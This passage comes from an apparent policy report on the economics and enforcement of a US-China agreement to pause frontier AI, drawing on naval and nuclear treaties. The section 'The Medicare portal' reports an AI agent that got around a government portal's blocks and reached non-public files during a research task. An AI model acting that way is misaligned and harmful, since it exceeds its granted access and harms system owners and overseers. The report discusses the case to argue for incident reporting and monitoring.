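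The valuation of about $18 billion assumes that the site earns $7.2 billion a year after running costs for three more years, and that the owner discounts future income by 10 percent a year. Chips usually lose their value because newer ones run newer models more cheaply. If a pause slowed that cycle and the site stayed competitive for five years instead of three, it would be worth about $27 billion, and the owner would have nothing to write down.

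Falling prices could make the write-down larger, because every owner would switch to inference at once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that an AI developer at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute to build stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If a pause moved the compute for building models to serving customers, the supply of inference would more than double. If customers then used more as prices fell but spent the same in total, each chip serving them would earn less than half of what it did before, the site would be worth under $9 billion, and the write-down would exceed $15 billion. An estimate for a single data centre based on today's prices will therefore be too optimistic, at least until demand catches up.

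Some owners will lose money even without an agreement. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026), a supercomputing specialist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, compares the cost of running models on chips bought in different years. Because memory is so expensive, a company that buys new chips in 2026 pays about 3.2 times as much for the same work as one whose older chips have already paid for themselves. Matsuoka calculates that demand for AI output would have to double roughly every year for four years for the planned data centres to earn back their cost. Companies that buy in 2026 fare worst if premium prices hold, while those that buy in 2028 and 2029 fare worst if competition lowers all prices. These scenarios rest on assumed prices, but they mean that negotiators should count only the losses that an agreement adds,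 even though owners of bad investments will be tempted to blame it for all their losses.

### The battleships of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began or planned more than thirty large warships between them. At a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that the three countries build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. He also named the ships that each should give up, starting with his own country's.

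| Country | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage, counting unfinished ships as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4, only just ordered | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 |

The United States had already spent about $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships. Yet the offer cost less than that figure suggests, because finishing the ships would have taken much more money, and Congress, which had asked the president to seek naval cuts, might not have provided it. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain owed the United States over $4 billion from the war. All three governments could save money by stopping, and each could tell its voters that the others were stopping too. The older ships on the list had little military value left.

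The five-power treaty of 6 February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, set the ratio of American, British and Japanese capital ships at 5:5:3. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. Japanese admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American total, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

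Sunk cost caused trouble over one ship, the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her as unfinished, but Japan said she was already in service, and Japanese citizens, including schoolchildren, had donated money towards her. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. To restore the balance, the United States finished two of the battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain won the right to build two new ones. Hughes's proposal would have left the three navies with several fewer modern battleships.

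The treaty also let countries save part of their investment by turning unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. By one American estimate, a new carrier would cost $27.1 million, while converting an unfinished battlecruiser would cost $22.4 million beyond the $6.7 million already spent on it. The navy could not recover the $6.7 million either way, so conversion was $4.7 million cheaper, even though total spending on the ship would reach $29.1 million. The United States converted two battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. The battleship *Washington*, about three-quarters complete, had no such second use, and the US Navy sank it in weapons tests in November 1924.

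Conversion saved money, but it also preserved military power that the negotiators underestimated. The converted carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they let owners convert training centres to inference and millions of running copies of existing models turned out to matter more than a new model.

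Governments kept to the limits on capital ships for most of the treaty's life and competed instead in cruisers, which a conference in 1927 failed to limit. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited cruisers too and extended the building holiday to 1936. By then many Japanese officers regarded the ratio as a humiliation, and civilian control over them was failing. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan left because it no longer accepted inferior status and because its leaders wanted an empire in China that the other powers opposed, not because of the original write-off.

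The case shows that governments can abandon expensive unfinished weapons when each side gives something up and saves money by doing so. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the governments owned the ships and the ships earned no revenue.

### Warheads sold as fuel

The American purchase of Soviet weapons uranium is a closer match in one respect, because the asset had commercial value. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited far more highly enriched uranium than it needed. Its economy was collapsing, and American officials feared that thieves might sell the material. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in a newspaper article that the United States buy it to fuel power stations.

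Russia and the United States signed an agreement in February 1993 under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from roughly 20,000 dismantled warheads over 20 years. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, whereas most nuclear power stations use fuel with less than 5 percent. Russian plants mixed each tonne with about 29 tonnes of barely enriched uranium and shipped the resulting fuel material to the United States. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion, and for much of the agreement's term the fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity.

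The sale worked without a subsidy for most of its life because power companies would have bought fuel anyway. But the new supply hurt other producers. American uranium companies had already brought a trade case against cheap Soviet imports, and the resulting limits made it hard for Russia to sell part of the uranium it was owed. Russia suspended deliveries during the dispute, and in 1999 the US government paid $325 million for uranium that had piled up. The American buyer, USEC, began as a state corporation but was privatized in 1998, and from then on it had to answer to shareholders while carrying out the treaty.

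Russia gave up surplus material and kept enough for thousands of warheads, so the sale is weak evidence of whether a state would give up something it still wanted. Diluted uranium also had to be enriched again before it could be used in weapons, whereas an operator can switch an AI chip from serving customers to training a model by the next day if nobody stops them.

### Five ways to lower the loss

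Negotiators can reduce a write-off, spread it over time or move it to someone else.

| Method | Who bears what remains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continued inference | Owners, if prices fall | Keeps hardware that could return to training |
| Conversion to another use | Owners, who pay for the changes | Few other uses need so many AI chips |
| Phase-in | Owners, but later | Encourages a rush to build before the deadline |
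| Compensation | Taxpayers | Can reward reckless investment |
| Equal sacrifice | Both countries | They may disagree about what is equal |

Continued inference saves the most of the investment, because customers keep paying for it. Converting chips and sites to other uses could recover some of the rest. Scientific laboratories can use AI chips for weather models or drug research, and a factory could take over a site's power connection. Companies can also replace banned products with new ones, as the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals did. But no hospital or factory would pay what an AI developer pays for 100,000 chips with very fast links between them.

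A phase-in lets owners use up what they have already bought. It works best if it covers only assets that existed before a fixed date, since companies would otherwise order as much as possible before the rules took effect. It also reduces security. Gan models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computers, doubling their compute every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips.

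In Gan's example, an agreement benefits both sides only until about month 19, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than either side gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates. Still, negotiators who let construction continue to protect investors are accepting a shorter agreement in exchange for a smaller write-off.

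Governments that compensate companies must decide how much to pay. Germany decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident to close its nuclear power stations by 2022. Its constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the owners were entitled to some compensation for certain investments and lost output, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, much less than they had claimed. For AI, a government could pay part of the recorded value of assets that companies bought before it announced the talks. Paying what the owners had hoped to earn would be far more expensive, and would reward the companies that had invested most heavily in expectation of a race. American taxpayers have already borne part of the cost of these assets, because a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full price of new equipment from taxable profit in the first year.

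Equal sacrifice could mean giving up the same share of hardware or the same amount. Suppose the United States has 80 units and China has 20. If each gives up a quarter, they keep 60 and 15, and the American lead remains four to one, although the United States has written off four times as much. If each gives up ten units, they keep 70 and 10, and the lead grows to seven to one. The United States would object to the first formula and China to the second. China might also object to the first, because a ratio that matches the balance of power at signing can become intolerable once the weaker country has grown, as the 5:3 naval ratio did for Japanese officers.

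### Chips that run AI but cannot train it

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan for a pause that would keep most AI services running. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run approved models but would be of no practical use for training new ones. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. The researchers think such a "hardwired pause" could last ten years or more.

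Chip designers can leave out operations that training requires but inference does not. More drastically, they can build one model's weights permanently into the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto startup, has done this with a small 8-billion-weight model from Meta. The company claims its chip is about 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but nobody outside the company had published a test when AI Central described the product in *Hardwired*. Frontier-class models are far larger. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model with public weights, has 744 billion.

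Three of the researchers defend the plan's economics in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They argue that countries would keep the income from running existing models and lose only what further training would have brought. They also expect a pause to make single-model chips a better investment. Few companies want such chips now because a better model soon makes the built-in one outdated.

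AMD, an American chip designer, has agreed to buy Taalas, which makes chips with a specific AI model built in. One analyst quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* warned that such a chip becomes obsolete when its model does. A pause on new models would remove most of that risk. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model during the pause, they could correct a software version in a day, while owners of chips with that model built in might have to throw them away.

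The op-ed gives no figure for the loss to owners of existing chips, which depends mostly on the timetable. In the $40 billion example, a site that may run its chips for three more years is worth about $18 billion. If it must retire them after two years, it is worth $12.5 billion and the write-down rises to $11.5 billion. If it must retire them after one, it is worth $6.5 billion and the write-down is $17.5 billion. A phase-out that followed the normal life of the hardware would add little to the owners' losses. But it would leave many chips capable of training in place during the first years, and inspectors would have to check that they were used only for inference.

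Suppliers would also lose money. Nvidia's main product would become illegal to make, and China's chip designers would have to abandon the kind of chip their government has paid them to develop. The researchers admit that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. High prices would help those companies repay their lenders, so a monopoly would be hidden compensation paid by customers. A regulator who forced prices down would protect customers but increase the write-off.

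Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that they studied only the case where both governments want a pause and can verify it. Holliday thought political willingness might be the hardest part.

### Would a pause let revenue catch up?

Albert Wenger, an American venture capitalist, argues that AI companies themselves would gain from a slowdown. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, published on Continuations, he proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. He writes that businesses are years away from using everything current models can do, so each further advance brings less revenue while spending keeps growing. No company dares to stop alone, but if all slowed down together, revenue could catch up with spending.

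The cash figures partly support this argument. If the four big companies had spent 30 percent less in the first nine months of 2026, they would have had about $149 billion more to repay debt or absorb losses. They would also avoid large training bills, because Matsuoka expects the cost of one frontier training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. A limit on new construction would protect the owners of existing sites by keeping out competitors. In this respect, Wenger's proposal is better for investors than a ban on training, which would free up a large amount of extra capacity for inference.

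But the $149 billion saved would be lost sales for chip designers, memory makers, builders and electrical firms, some of which have borrowed to expand. Wenger also offers no data for his claim about adoption. Some customers may be paying for today's models mainly because they expect better ones, and might spend less if they didn't.

He concedes that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but prefers a managed correction now to an unmanaged one after more years of borrowing. Whether that is the better choice depends on how likely the later crash is. Matsuoka gives a subjective probability of 25 percent to a scenario in which AI prices collapse. If a correction now is certain and the later crash has a 25 percent chance, the crash would have to do more than four times as much damage to justify the correction on financial grounds alone. A government that feared losing control of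 AI would have a further reason to accept the correction.

Investors are already nervous. LaC News24 reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in the first trading session after its October results, although profits across the industry were at a record. If a treaty convinced investors that growth would be much slower, share prices could fall before any company wrote down the value of its chips, and both pension savers and technology executives would lose money.

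Defaults could spread through contracts. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic rents a data centre with more than 200,000 AI chips from Elon Musk's company for about $1.25 billion a month. If a pause left Anthropic with more chips than it needed, it would either keep paying for idle machines or ask to be released from the contract. If the owner agreed, it would lose that income, and its lenders might then lose money too. Microsoft and Amazon have other businesses to help them through such losses, but a young company whose value depends on its next model may have nothing else to sell.

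The economy would adjust over time, though too late to help a bank whose borrower defaulted in the first three months. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the resources now devoted to AI could be used elsewhere. Electricians could build houses, and power companies could serve other customers. According to Matsuoka, the contract price of ordinary memory chips rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026 as manufacturers shifted production to AI. A slowdown would free up that capacity and make phones and laptops cheaper.

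Even supporters of a pause accept that growth matters to its politics. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to agree to temporarily halt frontier research. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor.

### Whether owners and treasuries could bear it

Financial regulators already have a suitable method, the stress test, which they have used on large banks since the 2008 crisis. A finance ministry would list the assets that a proposed limit affects, estimate their value under the permitted uses, and assume that every owner switches to those uses at the same time. It would then work out which companies could still pay their debts for two years if AI prices halved and the companies could not raise new money. It would also identify who had lent to the ones that failed. The result should include leases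 and the debts of separate building companies, because losses there are easiest to miss.

The large companies could probably absorb the losses. Seven of them, including Apple and the chip designer Broadcom, earned a combined net profit of $141.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24, so a $6 billion write-down on one data centre would hurt its owner but not endanger it. It is more doubtful whether the AI developers and the firms that rent computers to them could absorb such losses. A treasury does not have to save them all, but it has to know whether their failure would stop inference services that hospitals or banks depend on, and whether it could keep the machines running under new owners.

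A government that intends to accept the loss will say who pays for it. It will set a date after which new investments get no compensation, and keep to that date when companies complain. Private contracts are another sign, because lenders who take an agreement seriously will start asking what happens to a loan if a treaty bans training. It is a bad sign when companies speed up construction as the talks advance, when each government wants an exemption for its newest site, or when officials promise that nobody will lose anything.

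An agreement requires someone to accept losses only if it lowers the value of existing assets. A hotline, a register of data centres or a cap well above current models would cause little or no loss. If training is halted, someone has to bear the loss, but the two sides' losses need not be equal in money, and owners need not be fully compensated. Washington and Beijing could reduce the loss now at almost no cost by asking that new data centres be easy to convert to inference and that new leases state what happens if training becomes illegal.

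## Making promises a government can keep

An AI agreement would restrict companies that neither government owns, and it would have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Before relying on a promise, a rival needs to know what the other government can order its developers to do and whether the next government will keep those orders in place.

### What Washington can order

The US federal government has no general power to make a developer test a model, report an accident or stop a training run. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes states writing their own rules because Congress has passed no comprehensive law.

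Federal agencies rely mostly on the consent of AI developers. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give agencies up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its release, so that the agencies can test how well it attacks computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing such models of any government body. According to Asia Society, CAISI can make recommendations but cannot hold up a release.

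On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the findings and see that problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it gives no agency the power to fine a company that ignores it.

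Washington can act faster when an existing law applies. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Asia Society reports. But export law controls who receives a technology, and a rival would want to know whether the government can stop a company from building it. In 2023 President Biden used a law on defence production to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

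Individual US states impose the strictest enforceable duties. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models above 10^26 operations to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law lets a regulator halt a training run, and the fines are small relative to the size of these companies, at most $1 million per violation in California.

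The White House has tried to limit such laws. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge them in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 his staff told Utah's Senate leader that a bill with a 15-day reporting requirement was "unfixable", and it did not pass, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An official in Beijing could fairly conclude that the American government opposes the kind of rule it would need to keep an agreement.

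Congress may change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters.

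### What Beijing can order

China regulates AI services more tightly, but mainly once they reach the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess its security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a random sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content.

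The 2023 rules exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything, even though an accident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 could happen at that stage. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure, which is much sooner than California requires. But the duty falls on the operator of the affected network, and it is unclear whether it also covers a developer whose agent breaks into another organization's network.

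The Chinese government also has informal power that Washington lacks. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do this can probably stop a training run without a special law. It may have more trouble deciding which run to stop, because several ministries share responsibility for AI and, in Asia Society's assessment, none has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

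### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal blocked it, the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The Australian government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

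OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing its models' activity. On 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in, the company emailed a public mailbox at the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and were used to finding hoaxes in it. The agency took another five days to tell the national cybersecurity centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

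Washington could not have warned Canberra by hotline in June or July, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the intrusion yet. The company found it sometime in August, when between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had already passed, so a duty to report at once would have saved between 10 and 40 days. To save more, OpenAI would have had to search its agents' logs sooner, which a reporting law does not require unless it also sets rules for monitoring.

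California's law probably would not have applied even after August. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, and an agent that reads health statistics causes none of these.

Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister could complain directly to Sam Altman. Suppose the agent had broken into a Chinese government portal and Beijing had noticed in July. American officials would have said truthfully that they knew nothing about it, and Beijing would have had little reason to believe them.

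### From a company's report to a message abroad

The Medicare case supports Paul Triolo's point that the planned US-China incident channel depends on domestic reporting duties and an agreed threshold for notifying the other side. VOA reported that he thinks existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could provide the technical staff.

The threshold for companies to report incidents to their own government should be lower than the threshold for that government to report them to its rival. If companies report only what is serious enough to send abroad, each company decides what the rival learns, and officials cannot notice that several minor intrusions have the same cause. Companies also need to report serious incidents quickly. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A 15-day legal deadline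 for company reports would be far too long for such an incident.

Triolo's proposal would work even if the two countries' laws were very different. Each government needs to know only that the other's companies must report and that someone in the other's government reads the reports. The proposal doesn't require Washington to copy China's filing system or Beijing to adopt an American-style auditor.

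### Models that nobody can recall

A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers. But once the company has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, copy it and train away its safeguards, often at little cost. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would apply to the developer but not to people who already have the weights.

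This limits what either government can honestly promise. Beijing could forbid DeepSeek to publish its next model, but it could not withdraw R1. Washington likewise cannot withdraw the weights that American companies have released, and stolen weights are equally hard to recover. A promise about open models therefore has to cover future releases and require testing before publication, and each side has to plan for the models already in circulation.

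Restrictions at home can also send customers to models that no one can restrict. Asia Society suggests that the American order on Fable 5 may have pushed foreign companies to consider open Chinese models, because no American official could cut off access to them.

### Two negotiations at once

A government that controls its companies today may still be unable to commit itself for years. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with a foreign government and also needs the approval of people at home who can block the result, such as senators, ministries or generals. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements these people would accept. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

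Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many data-centre inspections each may carry out a year. The US Senate would reject fewer than six, and China's security services would block more than ten, so both countries could accept any number from six to ten. If a spying scandal makes senators insist on at least twelve, no number is acceptable to both, even though neither negotiator has changed position. Resistance at home can also help a negotiator. If senators insisted on at least nine, the American side could credibly refuse eight, and Beijing might give way. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate the resistance it faces at home.

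Putnam distinguished governments that choose to break their word from those that cannot keep it because their own side refuses to ratify the agreement. He called the latter involuntary defection. When trust is low, a rival can easily mistake it for deliberate defection.

Beijing's win-set is harder to see. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties and can be expected to approve whatever the leadership has signed. The people who could block an AI agreement are in the Communist Party, the army and the security ministries, and they would do so before anyone signs, usually in private.

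### SALT II, signed and never ratified

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Carter had satisfied Moscow but still needed 67 votes in the Senate. Critics thought the treaty left the Soviet Union with too many heavy missiles, and some senators wanted higher defence spending in return for their votes. In late summer the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba caused an uproar, although it had been there for years. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the treaty in November by only nine votes to six. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to put off the debate, and it never voted on the treaty.

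The treaty might have failed even without the invasion. But the invasion, which had nothing to do with missiles, ended its chances, and a dispute over Taiwan could do the same to an AI treaty.

Even so, both governments largely kept to the limits for years. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" as a candidate, yet he did not exceed its limits until November 1986, when the United States put cruise missiles on one more bomber than the treaty allowed. By then the treaty would have expired anyway. Each side had found the limits useful as long as the other observed them, which suggests that ratification matters less when an agreement is self-enforcing.

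### How three ratified treaties ended

Ratification did not make other arms treaties permanent.

| Treaty | How it ended | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | The United States gave six months' notice and left in June 2002 | It wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states | Russia renounced START II, a treaty that had never taken effect. The United States began placing interceptors in Alaska in 2004 |
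| INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States gave six months' notice and left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also pointed to China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover | Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile of a banned range. Russia ended its own declared restraint in August 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | It expired on 5 February 2026 | It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine | No treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but Trump called for a new treaty |

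Of the three treaties, only the INF Treaty ended over an accusation of cheating. Better inspections might have helped there, but they would not have saved the ABM Treaty, which the United States left because it had come to fear different enemies. The war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with compliance, ended New START's inspections while the treaty's limits were still in force.

George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. Members of the House sued, and a court dismissed the case. The requirement for a two-thirds vote in the Senate therefore makes a treaty hard to enter but does little to stop a later president from leaving it.

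Still, the ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years, the INF Treaty 31, and New START 15. A cap on training compute would probably become impossible to check much sooner than that. For AI, how an agreement ends may matter more than whether it lasts for decades. A government that gives six months' notice can spend those months buying chips and hiring researchers, so that it is ahead when the limit lapses. Negotiators could guard against this by continuing inspections for a year after the limits end.

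### Two leaders and a new Congress

US-China cooperation on AI currently depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves, and Trump has about two years left in office. "Trump is Xi's best option", the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two cabinet members who sat beside Trump in Shenzhen were Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest limits on chips for China.

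American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because diplomats and White House aides ran the dialogue without agencies that had technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute.

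Xi faces no election, and China removed the presidential term limit in 2018, so his promises may last longer than Trump's. But he is 73 and has no announced successor, and no Chinese court or opposition party could hold him to an agreement. Americans who doubt Beijing's word can point to its 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 no longer had any practical significance.

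The American midterm elections of November 2026 changed Washington's side of the two-level game. From January, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Crowell & Moring). Trump has reminded Democrats that he has "the power of the veto" (Reuters, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

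The new Congress may make it easier for Washington to control its companies. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new AI. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place. But Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. The president would probably veto a bill that only one party supports.

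Congress may also limit what a president can offer China. Leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. If that ban became law, a president could not offer Beijing access to those chips in return for a freeze without Congress. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the chip limits and the changed politics in Washington among the main threats to the present calm.

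### Treaty, executive agreement or parallel steps

An AI treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted. Even with all 56 Democrats in favour, it would need 11 Republicans, and their party, having just lost an election, might not want to give Trump's successor such a tool.

A US president can sign an executive agreement alone, and the next president can withdraw from it alone. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment of this kind. Trump withdrew from it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and about a year later Iran began to exceed them. A 1961 law also bars the government from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. That law might apply to a limit on military AI but not to a cap on commercial data centres.

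An executive agreement is also weak for AI because it would give the president no new power over private companies. Washington would probably need a statute in any case to impose a training cap on OpenAI or Google. Congress could use the same statute to approve the agreement, by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. A later president might leave the agreement, but the domestic limits would remain law until Congress repealed them. This seems the best form for a training cap, if Congress is willing.

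Two governments can take parallel unilateral steps without agreeing on a text. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. They moved fast because the Soviet Union was falling apart and a treaty would have taken too long. But neither side had a right to inspect the other, and the United States later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Parallel steps would suit incident reporting, which each government needs for its own safety whether or not the other follows. They would suit a training cap less well, because each side would interpret its own limit.

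### What a rival should look for

A promise to restrict companies is worth little unless the government can enforce it at home, so domestic control looks necessary for any limit on training or release. Such control matters less for a promise about the government's own conduct, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A commitment that binds future leaders is helpful but not necessary. SALT II held for years without one, and an agreement that lasted only three years could still be worth having.

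Before relying on a promise, the other side's officials should look for these measures:

- **A legal duty to report.** It should cover models still in testing and intrusions that injure nobody, with a deadline in hours for the most serious cases and a requirement to monitor agents closely enough to find them.
- **Power to stop a run.** A named official can order a company to pause training or internal use, and has practised doing so. A power that exists only on paper may fail when a company goes to court.
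- **An agency that can judge the risk.** The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and clear roles for the other agencies. In China, the equivalent would be one body with both the technical staff and the authority to evaluate frontier models.
- **Protection for whistleblowers**, so that a government can learn what a company has not reported.
- **Checks before weights are published**, since no later order can recall them.
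- **Roots outside the leader's office.** In Washington this means a statute with votes from both parties, and in Beijing published rules and permanent staff who stay when a senior official falls from favour.

Failure would look much like the current American arrangement, in which companies choose their own auditors, the White House opposes the U.S. states that require reports, and a foreign government learns of an intrusion from an email in a public mailbox.

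## Enforcing an agreement across borders

A government with full control over its companies can still choose to break an agreement, and no higher authority can punish a great power for doing so. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling. Both countries have a veto in the Council, so it cannot penalise either of them for breaking an AI agreement. Any penalty would have to come from the other party, or from countries willing to act with it.

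### Four kinds of penalty

| Penalty, mildest first | Who can impose it | How fast | Cost to whoever imposes it | Against a great power | Against a smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal suspension | Any party | Days | Loses the restraint it wanted | Works if the cheat has not gained a decisive lead | Weak if the state has little to fear from others' AI |
| Loss of market access or supplies | The main buyer or supplier | Weeks to months | Lost sales, retaliation, new competitors | Hurts, until the target finds substitutes | Often strong |
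| Broad sanctions | A coalition with large banks and markets | Days to impose, years to bite | Higher prices, lost investments | Costly, but rarely changes a major policy | Stronger, if no great power helps the target |
| Sabotage or force | States with spies, hackers or missiles | Hours to months | Retaliation, possibly war | Very dangerous | Possible, but often only a delay |

**Reciprocal suspension** means that one side stops keeping its promises once the other has broken its own. It is the punishment in the repeated game described earlier, and a state can use it without anyone's permission. It can also be partial. If Beijing refused one inspection, Washington could refuse one too and keep the rest of the agreement in force.

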